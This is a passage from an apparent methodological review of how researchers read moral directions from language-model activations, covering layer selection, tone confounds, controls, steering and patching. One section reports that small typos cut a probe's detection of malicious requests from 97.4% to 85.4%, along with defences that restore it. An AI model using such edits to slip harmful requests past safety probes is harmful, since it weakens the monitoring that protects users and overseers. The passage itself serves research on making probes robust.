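A better reason to treat only the last layer as a special case is that scores there depend entirely on the next-token prediction, including its preference for frequent words. This is true however many layers a model has, and the dependence weakens in earlier layers. The reason Jin and colleagues give, loss of fluency, applies to changing late activations but not to reading them.

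A better practice is to test every layer. The researcher standardises the coordinates at each layer, finds the direction with one set of texts, chooses the layer with a second set and reports the result on a third. The third set is necessary because the highest of many noisy scores is usually above that layer's true accuracy. Suppose probes at 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the researcher tests them on 100 texts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score nearly 80% on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

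The same bias can distort a comparison between models. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of instruction tuning at the layer where the base model did best. This choice favors the base model, whose score at that layer is partly luck, so some of the reported drop in separation for Qwen2.5-7B (0.09 to 0.34, depending on the foundation) may be an artifact. The bias can't explain the increase of 0.35 for Care in Llama-3.1-8B, because it works in the other direction.

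Zhang and colleagues handled part of this well. They chose layers using abstract descriptions of values, then applied the same probes to stories about concrete events and to written reasoning about decisions, neither of which they had used to choose the layers. Each probe still scored higher on texts about its own value than on texts about other values. Their test on abstract descriptions is less convincing because it reused the texts from the layer selection.

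Researchers should also report the plateau, meaning all the layers that do about as well as the best one. The moral trajectories study did this with a fixed margin of 0.005. A margin based on sampling error would be easier to apply to other measures. For each layer, the researcher computes the difference from the best layer on each text, and includes the layer in the plateau if the average difference is within two standard errors of zero. Resampling the texts and repeating the sweep shows how often each layer scores best.

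Researchers should then repeat the moral comparison at several layers across the plateau. If breaking a promise scores worse than telling a white lie at layer 50 and better at layer 63, and both layers separate good acts from bad ones equally well, the scores don't support any ranking of the two.

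## Moral content, or something that accompanies it

Even if a researcher centres and standardises the activations and chooses the layer carefully, the resulting direction may track something other than morality. The direction comes from two groups of texts and picks up every consistent difference between them. Descriptions of good acts tend to be more cheerful than descriptions of bad ones, and the two groups may also differ in topic, wording, length or punctuation. Correcting the geometry doesn't remove these differences, because they are in the texts.

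### How a direction absorbs other differences

The formula for word frequency extends to any number of unwanted properties. If text $i$ has the value $c_{ik}$ on property $k$, and that property moves activations along $g_k$, the difference in means is

$$v_{\text{raw}} = (\bar a_A - \bar a_B)\,u + \sum_k (\bar c_{A,k} - \bar c_{B,k})\,g_k$$

A property drops out only if the two groups have the same average on it.

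Suppose that the only unwanted property is tone, meaning how pleasant a text sounds, and that $g$ is perpendicular to $u$. Good acts average 1 on both morality and tone, and bad acts average −1 on both, so the unit direction from bad to good is $(0.707, 0.707)$. A painful confession at $(1, -1.5)$ then scores −0.35, and a cheerful betrayal at $(-1, 1.5)$ scores 0.35.

A linear probe can do worse by relying mostly on tone when tone separates the groups more cleanly. For example, if texts within each group have a standard deviation of 1 on morality and 0.5 on tone, the ideal probe's weights are $2/1^2 = 2$ for morality and $2/0.5^2 = 8$ for tone. Standardising both coordinates before taking the difference in means also favours tone, giving it 1.6 times the weight of morality in the original units.

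In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a moral direction from 48 descriptions of good acts and 48 of bad acts. In the published examples, the good acts are mostly brave deeds by one person, such as carrying strangers out of a burning building. The bad acts involve a nuclear device, a swarm of nanobots, a missile system, an engineered virus and a deepfake. The direction may therefore partly separate personal courage from technological disaster.

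The researchers tested the direction on 464 other scenarios that people had rated, and the scores correlated significantly with the ratings. So the direction can't be only about technology, but it could still be partly about tone, because the acts that people condemn are usually unpleasant to read about. The researchers also checked that the scores did not follow the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather, but those checks wouldn't detect a dependence on tone.

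### Six moral foundations in one model

Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes for moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B on much more closely matched sentences. Each of the 240 pairs has one moral sentence and one neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic, so the directions run from neutral to moral content, not from bad to good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidates, and automatic checks and a language-model judge removed poor matches. The pairs cover six foundations, the usual five plus liberty, with 32 training pairs and 8 test pairs for each.

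All six probes reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though with 16 test sentences each, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Comparing the six probe directions is more informative. Their cosines would be near 1 if every probe had found the same general detector of moral topics, and near 0 if the probes had found six unrelated detectors. At layer 7, the cosines averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 across pairs of foundations.

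To find out whether any six probes would have this much in common, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more on sentiment, register (style of language), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These probes had the same number of training pairs as the moral probes, and each sentence had its own neutral twin. In another version, six non-moral concepts shared one pool of 40 neutral sentences.

| Directions compared, OLMo-2 1B | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine |
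|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | matched to each moral sentence | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | matched to each sentence | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | one shared pool | 0.53 |
| Six random directions | none | about 0 |

The third row shows how easily a choice of neutral texts can create a shared component. Let $p_i$ be the average activation for concept $i$ and $n$ the average for the shared neutral pool, both measured from the overall mean. Each difference in means is $p_i - n$, and the dot product of two of them is

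$$(p_i - n)^\top(p_j - n) = p_i^\top p_j - n^\top(p_i + p_j) + \lVert n \rVert^2$$

If $p_i$, $p_j$ and $n$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the dot product of $p_i - n$ and $p_j - n$ is 1 and each difference has length $\sqrt 2$, so the cosine is 0.5. The concepts have nothing in common, but the cosine is positive because both directions point away from the same neutral sentences. With separate neutral sets whose averages are also perpendicular, the cosine would be 0. The study used probes instead of differences in means, but its figure of 0.53 is close to 0.5.

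The matched non-moral set is also good evidence against a purely geometric explanation of the 0.26. It came from the same model and layer, with the same recipe and number of pairs. If a shared mean, an outlier dimension or the growth of activations had pushed the moral directions together, it should have pushed the others together too. Changes during training also support this conclusion. The six moral directions had a mean cosine of only 0.06 over the later layers before training, which rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and then fell slowly to 0.29.

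Reblitz-Richardson goes further and calls the shared component moral-specific, about 20 times as large as in the non-moral set. The ratio means little because its denominator is almost zero, and the difference of 0.22 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.24) is a better summary. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern, while tense and sentiment don't belong to a common category. Six probes for different sports would be a fairer comparison. They would probably share a component for sport, which would show how much six varieties of one subject normally have in common.

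### Emotional charge

Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than their neutral twins. A sentence about betrayal or cruelty is upsetting even when its twin has the same length, structure and topic, so all six moral directions could share a component for emotional charge.

The sentiment probe in the non-moral set doesn't rule this out. The study compared it with other non-moral probes, such as those for tense and number, and its low cosines with those don't show how closely it aligns with the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing test, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences paired with matched neutral ones, and leaves the question open. The set could include sentences about a storm destroying a house or a child's joy at the first snow. If directions built from such sentences aligned with the component that the moral foundations share, emotional charge would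 be the simpler explanation.

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models' moral judgments shift with the emotions a narrator expresses, even when those emotions aren't directly related to the act. Pleasant emotions mostly make acts more acceptable to the models and unpleasant ones make them less acceptable, with exceptions such as remorse, which makes acts more acceptable. Human annotators showed no such systematic shifts. A direction that tracked only emotional tone could therefore agree fairly well with a model's verdicts, so such agreement doesn't show that a direction tracks moral content.

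### Changing the recipe or the dataset

The size of the shared component also depends on how the researcher estimates the directions. At the first layer, the six probe directions had a mean cosine of 0.22, while directions computed as differences in means from the same sentences had a mean cosine of 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that probes capture more of what is specific to each foundation, while differences in means keep more of what the foundations share.

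Noise could explain the gap equally well. For a single foundation, the two recipes gave directions with a cosine of only about 0.7. Suppose each probe direction $w_i$ is the difference-in-means direction $m_i$ plus an extra part $e_i$ that is perpendicular to everything else and unrelated between foundations:

$$w_i = q\,m_i + \sqrt{1 - q^2}\;e_i, \qquad \cos(w_i, w_j) = q^2\cos(m_i, m_j)$$

With $q = 0.7$, a cosine of 0.41 falls to 0.20, close to the 0.22 in the study. The extra part could be real information about each foundation or an accident of the 64 training sentences, and the arithmetic is the same either way. An accident is plausible at this layer because none of the six directions passed the study's test of stability under resampling.

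A third method, PCA on the differences between paired sentences, did badly. Its directions had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.26 with the probes' directions. The paper attributes this to the small number of pairs. Another possible cause is that standard PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs. Here that average is the difference in means, so subtracting it would remove most of the moral signal.

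Changing the dataset made even more difference. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions in OLMo-2 7B from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which psychologists wrote and tested on people, using five vignettes per foundation. The cosine between the two datasets' directions for the same foundation was 0.19 for care and 0.07 for authority, and the highest was 0.21, for liberty. Directions for different foundations within the first dataset, built the same way, were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41.

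With so few vignettes, part of the disagreement must be noise. The cosines are still too high to be chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines within 0.02 of zero. But the paper doesn't give the cosine between the care direction from one dataset and the loyalty direction from the other. Without it, we can't tell whether the two care directions are similar because both capture care or only because both separate moral from neutral text.

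The finer structure among the foundations is uncertain too. Moral Foundations Theory divides them into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that bind groups (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The directions did not fall into these groups, but there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two threes, so the test could not have given a p-value below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson reports that care and sanctity clustered together most consistently, and suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable. In all three published cosine tables, however, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair. The clustering may have put them together because neither was close to any other foundation.

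The same caution applies to moral dilemmas. The study trained probes on stories in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain. It then measured how much of each dilemma direction lay in the plane of the two foundations involved:

$$S = \lVert P\,v_{\text{dilemma}} \rVert^2$$

where $P$ is the projection onto that plane. The average at the best layer was 0.118, against 0.044 for planes of unrelated foundations, so dilemmas do resemble their components a little. The paper's explanation for the other 88% is that the model represents moral tension itself. But each probe had only 16 training pairs, and the dilemmas were narratives while the foundation sentences were plain statements. Even two directions for the same foundation share at most 4% of their squared length when they come from different datasets, so noise and style could account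 for most of the remainder.

The change from statements to narratives also moved the zero point. Foundation probes trained on statements ranked the moral narrative above its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs. But with their original thresholds, the probes for authority and loyalty separated moral from neutral narratives little better than chance.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

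A direction meant to capture moral goodness may also pick up other kinds of goodness. Cho and colleagues tested this with sentences that vary the kinds independently. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For a second set of 68 sentences, they added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a cheap Casio watch in one sentence and a very expensive Patek Philippe in another.

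People distinguished the qualities well, and their ratings of morality and grammaticality had a correlation of only 0.05. The models rated the same sentences on a scale from −10 to 10, and many distinguished the qualities less well than people did. The table gives the correlations for a few models.

| Model | Grammar ratings with moral value | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with moral value | Price ratings with actual price (log) |
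|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.05 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. A sentence about funding clean water got 9.29 for grammar despite saying "retirement saving" instead of "retirement savings". The influence ran mostly from moral content to the other ratings. Moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price, and they correlated with people's at 0.91 or more in every chat model.

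To test whether the models were just reacting to bad acts and bad grammar both being unusual, the researchers selected sentences whose perplexity was similar at every level of grammar. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.40. Larger models were not generally less affected.

Cho and colleagues then looked for the same mixing in the activations. They built directions for moral, grammatical and economic value by difference in means and projected each sentence's last-token activation onto them. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammatical scores peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. Moral and economic scores correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but at −0.80 in layer 17. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B had similar reversals.

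These results are harder to interpret than the ratings. If a model treated moral and economic value as the same thing, the correlation should not change sign between layers. An outlier dimension could produce both signs. Suppose two directions each give a weight of 0.1 to an outlier coordinate with a standard deviation of 15, and the rest of each score is independent with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then correlate at $2.25/3.25 = 0.69$, or −0.69 if one of the weights is negative. The researchers did not standardise the coordinates or compare the correlations with those for random directions.

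The 68 sentences are also far from independent. The four versions of each action have about the same moral value, so the effective sample size is closer to 17. With 17 independent observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.75 correlation is well above that threshold, though choosing the best layer may have inflated it. The early-layer economic correlations of 0.25 to 0.37 are below the threshold.

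Finally, the researchers changed the moral component of the activations while the models rated the sentences:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,v\,v^\top x$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this removes the component along $v$, and with $\alpha = 2$ it flips the component's sign. Removal gave no reliable results in the validation tests, and all the reported results come from reversal, although the abstract calls the intervention ablation, which normally means removal. In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing the moral component improved the grammar ratings at some middle layers and raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. The correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

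A correlation of 0.68 after the reversal means that the model must carry much of its moral information in other ways. This may also be why removing the direction wasn't enough. If the direction carries about half of the moral influence on price ratings, reversing it would cancel the other half, while removing it would leave that half in place. However, reversal also flips the contribution of the shared mean, which moves every activation by $-2(v^\top\mu)\,v$, whatever the sentence is about. Ratings of animal sizes and other control subjects did not change consistently, so general damage is an unlikely explanation, but subtracting the mean first would have made the test cleaner.

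### Moral judgment or judgment in general

A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" combines moral content, a request for a verdict on conduct and the word "morally". Liga and colleagues built their 227 pairs of phrases to separate these features. In 80 pairs, the two versions differ morally, as in comforting or mocking a crying child. In 107, they differ by another standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a trip), etiquette, taste or sound reasoning. In the other 40, one thing or situation is better than another, but nobody's conduct is being judged. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed.

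The main test concerned attention heads, the separate units inside an attention block. The researchers ran a model on the worse phrase but copied in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved towards words such as "good" and "right". For pair $i$ and head $h$, call this effect $e_{ih}$. They divided it by the total over all heads:

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

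The division matters a great deal. Without it, an earlier comparison in Llama-3.2-1B found that 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral prompts than on neutral ones. But the neutral prompts also had different endings and answer words. When the comparison used non-moral judgments in the same "is morally" frame, the average effect was only 1.03 times as large on moral pairs as on non-moral ones, down from 2.25 times with the neutral prompts.

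In each of 14 models, the researchers took the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality in the earlier comparison and tested them on the new pairs. The heads' share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other judgments of conduct when the prompt ended in "is morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07), and 0.90 times when it ended in "is" (0.84 to 0.96). The heads turned out to be involved in judging conduct by any standard, not just a moral one.

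The researchers computed the average difference in activations between acceptable and unacceptable phrases, once from the moral pairs and once from the other judgments of conduct. The two directions were similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. Many moral scores use a direction from condemned to praised acts, which may therefore mostly be a direction from bad to good of any kind. Some of the overlap may come from the prompts, because they all start with two examples that end in "is good" and "is bad". The last activation therefore prepares the same answer words whether or not the phrase is about morality.

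The internal features that responded to the word "morally" did so largely regardless of the phrase before it. When the prompt ended in "morally", phrases about things, such as a harvest after steady rain, activated these features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. When a moral phrase was followed by "socially" instead, the features activated about half as strongly as usual, and with "logically" about a third as strongly. They barely activated when "Morally speaking" opened the sentence instead.

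Even so, given a few examples and a prompt ending in "is a matter of", the models chose the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time. A linear probe also identified the standard with 83% accuracy from the output of the ten selected heads, but it did just as well with ten random heads. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a component specialises in morality, because the information may be readable almost everywhere in the model.

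The hardest test used 23 "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The act and the danger are the same, but the first is a moral matter and the second is mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked the moral twin 90% of the time. Topic can't explain this, but the classifier might have learned to detect whether somebody else is affected, which is a large part of what makes an act a moral matter but not all of it.

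### A typo can move an activation further than a new prompt

Small differences in spelling and punctuation can also affect a score. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced one letter in a word with an adjacent one on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after. At the position of the typo, the activation rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average angle between two entirely different prompts was only 34.6 degrees.

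The researchers measured the two angles at different positions, so the comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. The 34.6 degrees comes from the marker that ends the user's turn. This token is the same in every prompt, so its activations have a lot in common, whereas the typo's angle comes from the token that the typo changed. A typo's effect also fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. At the end marker, a typo ten tokens earlier rotated the activations by 4.7 degrees. Changing the final question mark to a full stop rotated them by 7.9 degrees, and changing it to a slash rotated them by 26.4.

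A large rotation of an activation doesn't have to change its moral score, because the effect depends on how far the activation moves along the direction the researcher reads. If an activation of length $R$ rotates by $\theta$ without changing length, it moves a distance of $2R\sin(\theta/2)$, or $0.85R$ for 50 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical movement along a random direction is 1/64 of that distance.

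David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious requests from the activation at the end marker, with a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of harmless ones. An average of 3.3 character edits per message cut the detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Averaging activations over the last 16 tokens reduced this 12-point loss to 0.9 points, though typos in every second word still lowered detection by 4.5 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there reduced the 12-point loss to 0.6 points.

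The same could happen to a moral score read from the last token, especially if one group of texts has more typos than the other. Correcting the spelling and ending every text with the same punctuation is an easy precaution.

### Choosing controls

Random directions are the most common control and one of the weakest. Compared with them, the non-moral concepts with a shared neutral pool would look closely related, since 0.53 is far above anything random directions produce. A better control repeats the whole procedure on a different subject, as Reblitz-Richardson did with the matched non-moral concepts. Researchers can also shuffle the labels of the original texts and build a direction from the new groups, which keeps the texts and their geometry but breaks the link to morality.

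Resampling tests only whether a direction depends heavily on a few sentences. Each draw of 32 pairs with replacement contains about 20 different pairs, so a direction that relied on a few of them would change between draws. A stable direction may still depend on something that all the sentences have in common. If every moral sentence in a dataset were longer than its twin, a direction that tracked length would be very stable. In OLMo-2 1B, most foundation directions from layer 6 onwards had cosines above 0.8 with their resampled versions, while in the 7B model, directions from the two datasets had cosines of at most 0.21 with each other.

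The selection of heads also needs a control, because heads chosen for responding strongly to one set of moral pairs will tend to respond more strongly to moral pairs again, even if they have nothing to do with morality. Liga and colleagues therefore also chose heads on the non-moral judgments and tested whether those heads responded more strongly to non-moral pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, there was almost no moral effect to explain, since heads chosen on moral pairs responded more strongly to new moral pairs by a factor of only 1.04. For heads chosen on the non-moral judgments, the factor for new pairs of their own kind was 1.01.

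A more demanding test of a direction uses kinds of text that were absent from its training data. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, trained probes for five factors in blame, such as whether a person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. Their controlled stories covered eight types of scenario, and they trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth. Vocabulary specific to military exercises, for instance, would not help a probe on the other types. In the larger models, accuracy for intention and duty approached 90%, compared with 50% for chance. That figure pools the controlled stories with rewritten forum posts, which the researchers split at random, so it only partly measures accuracy on new scenario types.

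The same study compared its probes with three simpler alternatives. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, and probes given only 64 random combinations of the coordinates generally did worse than the full ones. The third alternative used no language model, only the words in each story, weighted by how distinctive they were. The full probes beat it at most layers in the three larger models. Many moral probes need this comparison with word counts, because if word counts alone can separate the groups, high accuracy on activations is no evidence that the model understood the acts.

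A probe can perform much worse on new data even when the task stays the same. In the typo study, the probe for malicious requests had an AUC of 0.998 when its test texts came from the same 29 datasets as its training texts. AUC measures how well a probe ranks examples, and 0.5 is chance. David and colleagues then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 for the five types of probe they tried, with no typos added.

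If a researcher already suspects a particular confound, it is possible to remove it from the direction. Yu, Kong and colleagues put the weight vectors of their other probes into the columns of a matrix $W$ and subtracted whatever those could reproduce:

$$\hat v = w - W\,(W^\top W + \gamma I)^{-1}\,W^\top w$$

where $\gamma$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. A researcher could put directions for sentiment, length and formality into $W$. This makes the moral direction nearly perpendicular to them, though perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated would go too far the other way. Cruel acts really are unpleasant, so some of the moral information would disappear with the tone.

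Texts that vary morality and tone separately avoid this problem. The researcher writes equal numbers of cheerful and sad accounts of good acts, and does the same for bad acts. In the two-coordinate example, these four kinds of text lie at $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The difference in means between good and bad is $(2,0)$, which has no tone component. The same texts can test an existing direction. Their scores along $(0.707, 0.707)$ are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so changing the tone from cheerful to sad moves the score as much as changing the act from good to bad.

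Cho and colleagues varied morality and grammar separately in this way, but not morality and tone. That would be harder because cheerful accounts of cruelty are rare outside fiction and irony, and a model may respond to their oddness. A researcher would have to check that texts with all four combinations of morality and tone have similar perplexity, as Cho and colleagues did for grammar.

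## Whether the model uses the direction when it judges

A direction can separate good acts from bad ones, pass every control for topic and tone, and still have no effect on the model's verdicts. A probe shows only that the activations contain some information, and the later layers may not use it. A researcher needs to know whether changing the activations along the direction also changes the verdicts before treating a moral score as evidence of the model's own attitude.

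### Steering, removal and patching

Researchers test this by altering activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, removal subtracts the activation's component along it, and patching swaps in the activation from a run on another text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v, \qquad h' = h_{\text{other}}$$

The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher compares the verdicts with and without the change. A verdict can be measured, for instance, as the score for "Yes" as the next word minus the score for "No". A small change moves this verdict score by about $g^\top(h' - h)$, where $g$ is the score's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, whereas a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on $g$.

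Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the verdict score is 10 times the first. Sympathetic accounts of an act lie at $(0, 1)$ and condemning ones at $(0, -1)$. A probe can separate them perfectly, but both have a verdict score of 0, so the difference doesn't affect the verdict. Suppose noise also tilts the researcher's estimate of the separating direction slightly, to $v = (0.1, 0.995)$. Steering along $v$ with $\alpha = 2$ raises the verdict score from 0 to 2. Removing $v$ moves the two accounts to about $(-0.1, 0.01)$ and $(0.1, -0.01)$, so their verdict scores become about −1 and 1. From either result, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the framing. Patching gives the right answer, because copying $(0, 1)$ into the run on the condemning account leaves the verdict score at 0.

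Patching has the advantage of using only activations that the model really produces. But it copies everything those activations encode about the other text at once, so it can show that a certain layer and token carry the information that decides the verdict without showing which direction carries it.

A researcher can also remove a component of the model instead of a direction. Liga and colleagues removed the ten attention heads they had located in each model and tested the models on 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark. The difference in verdict between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios shrank by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when they removed ten random heads. The models clearly use the located heads to judge, but the same heads also serve judgments of etiquette and prudence, so a causal effect on moral verdicts doesn't show that a component is specifically moral.

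### Framing before and after instruction tuning

*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared the base (pretrained) version of Gemma-3-4B with the instruction-tuned one. The researchers took 50 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones* and wrote each in three framings of the same event: sympathetic to the person who acted, condemning, and abstract. The verdict score was the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" at the last token.

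They also measured how closely the framing lined up with the answer. The framing direction is the difference in means between the sympathetic and condemning versions, and the judgment direction is the difference between two unembedding rows:

$$\rho_\ell = \cos\big(\bar h_\ell^{\text{sym}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{cond}},\; w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}\big)$$

| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
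|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, best layer | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Cosine of framing and judgment directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Verdict score, sympathetic minus condemning | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Dilemmas where the sympathetic version scored higher | 51% | 83% |

Konrad and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already represents moral framing and that tuning changes only whether the model uses it when it judges. The contrast in verdicts is very large. It is less certain that the probes detected *moral* framing, since their accuracy was at least 0.85 at every layer of both models, including the earliest. In one published example, about a mass killing, the killer narrates the sympathetic version and a refugee boy narrates the condemning one, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting who is speaking. On ten dilemmas with the same style, length and emotional vocabulary in each framing,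 the tuned model's verdicts still shifted by 10.78. Style therefore doesn't explain the verdicts, though it may explain some of the probes' accuracy.

The prompt could explain the pretrained model's lack of response. A model that only continues text may not follow the question with an answer, in which case "Yes" and "No" are both unlikely next words. Liga and colleagues found this problem in Llama-3.2-1B. Evaluative words got only 2% to 16% of the next-word probability, but adding two example sentences raised their share to between 31% and 63%. With such examples, pretrained models did give moral verdicts, and most of the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning. The pretrained Gemma might also respond to framing if the prompt made an answer likely.

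The claim about tuning is also based on only one pair of models. Nine other instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, shifted their verdicts in the same direction, by 3.60 to 17.75, but the study didn't test their pretrained versions.

### What the cosine misses

The shared mean and the growth of activations with depth don't affect the cosine in this study, but outlier dimensions can still distort it. If the two framings differ by 1 unit along the judgment direction and by 5 units on an unrelated outlier coordinate, the cosine is only $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.20$. The researchers standardised the inputs to their probes, but their formula for the cosine uses the original activations.

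Dividing by length to get the cosine causes another problem. Park and colleagues argue that the dot product of an activation difference and an unembedding difference is meaningful in the last layer, but that the two lengths depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The shift in the verdict also depends on those lengths, so the cosine doesn't reliably indicate the size of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine peaked at 0.25, not far below Gemma's 0.31, yet the verdict shifted by only 3.60. Konrad and colleagues suggest that later layers amplify the framing less in Llama, but differences in length could also explain the small shift.

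The paper emphasises that the cosine was 8.4 times larger after tuning, but the denominator of that ratio is the pretrained model's average over all layers, 0.024, which is about what random directions would give. The rise from 0.04 to 0.31 is more informative, and it is too large to be chance.

The cosine fell from 0.31 when other word pairs replaced "Yes" and "No". It never exceeded about 0.05 for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". It reached 0.17 for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but only 0.09 for "right" and "wrong" and 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified". The researchers infer that the framing contributes to evaluation in general, but the numbers fit a narrower explanation at least as well: layer 25 is already preparing the word "Yes" or "No". Pleasantness alone doesn't explain the alignment, because positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather gave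 a cosine of only 0.02 at that layer.

The patching results reveal a more basic limitation. For each dilemma, the researchers copied the last token's activation from one framing into a run on the other and measured how much of the gap in verdict the copy reproduced:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}{s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}$$

They did this at layer 20, using the 83 dilemmas where the gap was at least 2. Copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one recovered 0.885 of the gap, and copying the other way recovered 0.521. For a dilemma with the average verdict scores, about 0.1 for the sympathetic version and −12 for the condemning one, the first copy would lower the verdict to about −10.6 and the second would raise it to about −5.7. The tuned model already leans towards condemnation, averaging −8 on the abstract versions, and the researchers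 think this is why copying a condemning activation recovers more of the gap.

The cosine at layer 20 was still below 0.05, so the last token's activation already held much of what would decide the verdict in directions that the cosine hardly registered. Like the logit lens, the cosine detects only content that already points towards the answer words. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that the pretrained model doesn't use the framing. The stronger evidence is that its verdicts didn't change. Patching can't add to this, because calculating $R$ would mean dividing by a gap close to zero.

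The researchers also removed four directions that captured most of the difference between framings in the tuned model, after making them perpendicular to the judgment direction. The table shows how much of the shift in verdict each removal eliminated.

| Removed directions | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment direction only | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| Four framing directions, perpendicular to it | 82% | 82% | 52% |
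| Four random directions, largest of 20 trials | 23% | 5% | 29% |

In the middle layers, most of the framing's influence passes through directions that have no component along "Yes" minus "No". The 82% may be a little high because the directions came from the same 100 dilemmas. Random directions are also a lenient comparison.

### Different ethical theories with the same effect

Several directions can affect a verdict in the same way. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* studied six moral systems in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction within a small shared subspace that encodes endorsement, but in causal tests one system's direction could replace another's. How well this worked depended on which system was replaced. The study also found this subspace in pretrained models, and reports that supervised fine-tuning reshaped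 it more than later preference training did.

Distinct directions can have similar effects on a model's verdict. Suppose a Kantian direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, a utilitarian one is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, and the verdict depends only on the first coordinate, which represents approval. Their cosine is 0.36, so a probe can easily distinguish them. Steering with either raises the verdict by the same amount, because both have the same approval component. A researcher who tested only the Kantian direction would wrongly conclude that it controls Kantian reasoning.

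Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested directions for two theories. Kantian deontology asks whether the rule behind an act is one that everyone could follow, while act utilitarianism looks only at how much the act improves or worsens people's lives. They recorded activations while three models read moral dilemmas, first with a neutral instruction and then with an instruction to apply one of the theories. Subtracting the neutral activations from the instructed ones gave a steering vector for each theory. Another language model scored the answers to new dilemmas from 0 to 1 for how far they applied each theory.

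Asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by between 0.75 and 1 point. The steering vectors moved both scores alike. In every configuration of the main experiment, the matching vector's advantage over its competitor was below 1/12 of a point. At the higher steering strength, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of those answers differed from the unsteered ones, so the vectors did change the answers, but not in a way specific to one theory.

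The geometry explains why. With both vectors scaled to length one, write them as a shared part plus or minus a specific part:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d, \qquad \cos(v_K, v_U) = 1 - 2\lVert d \rVert^2$$

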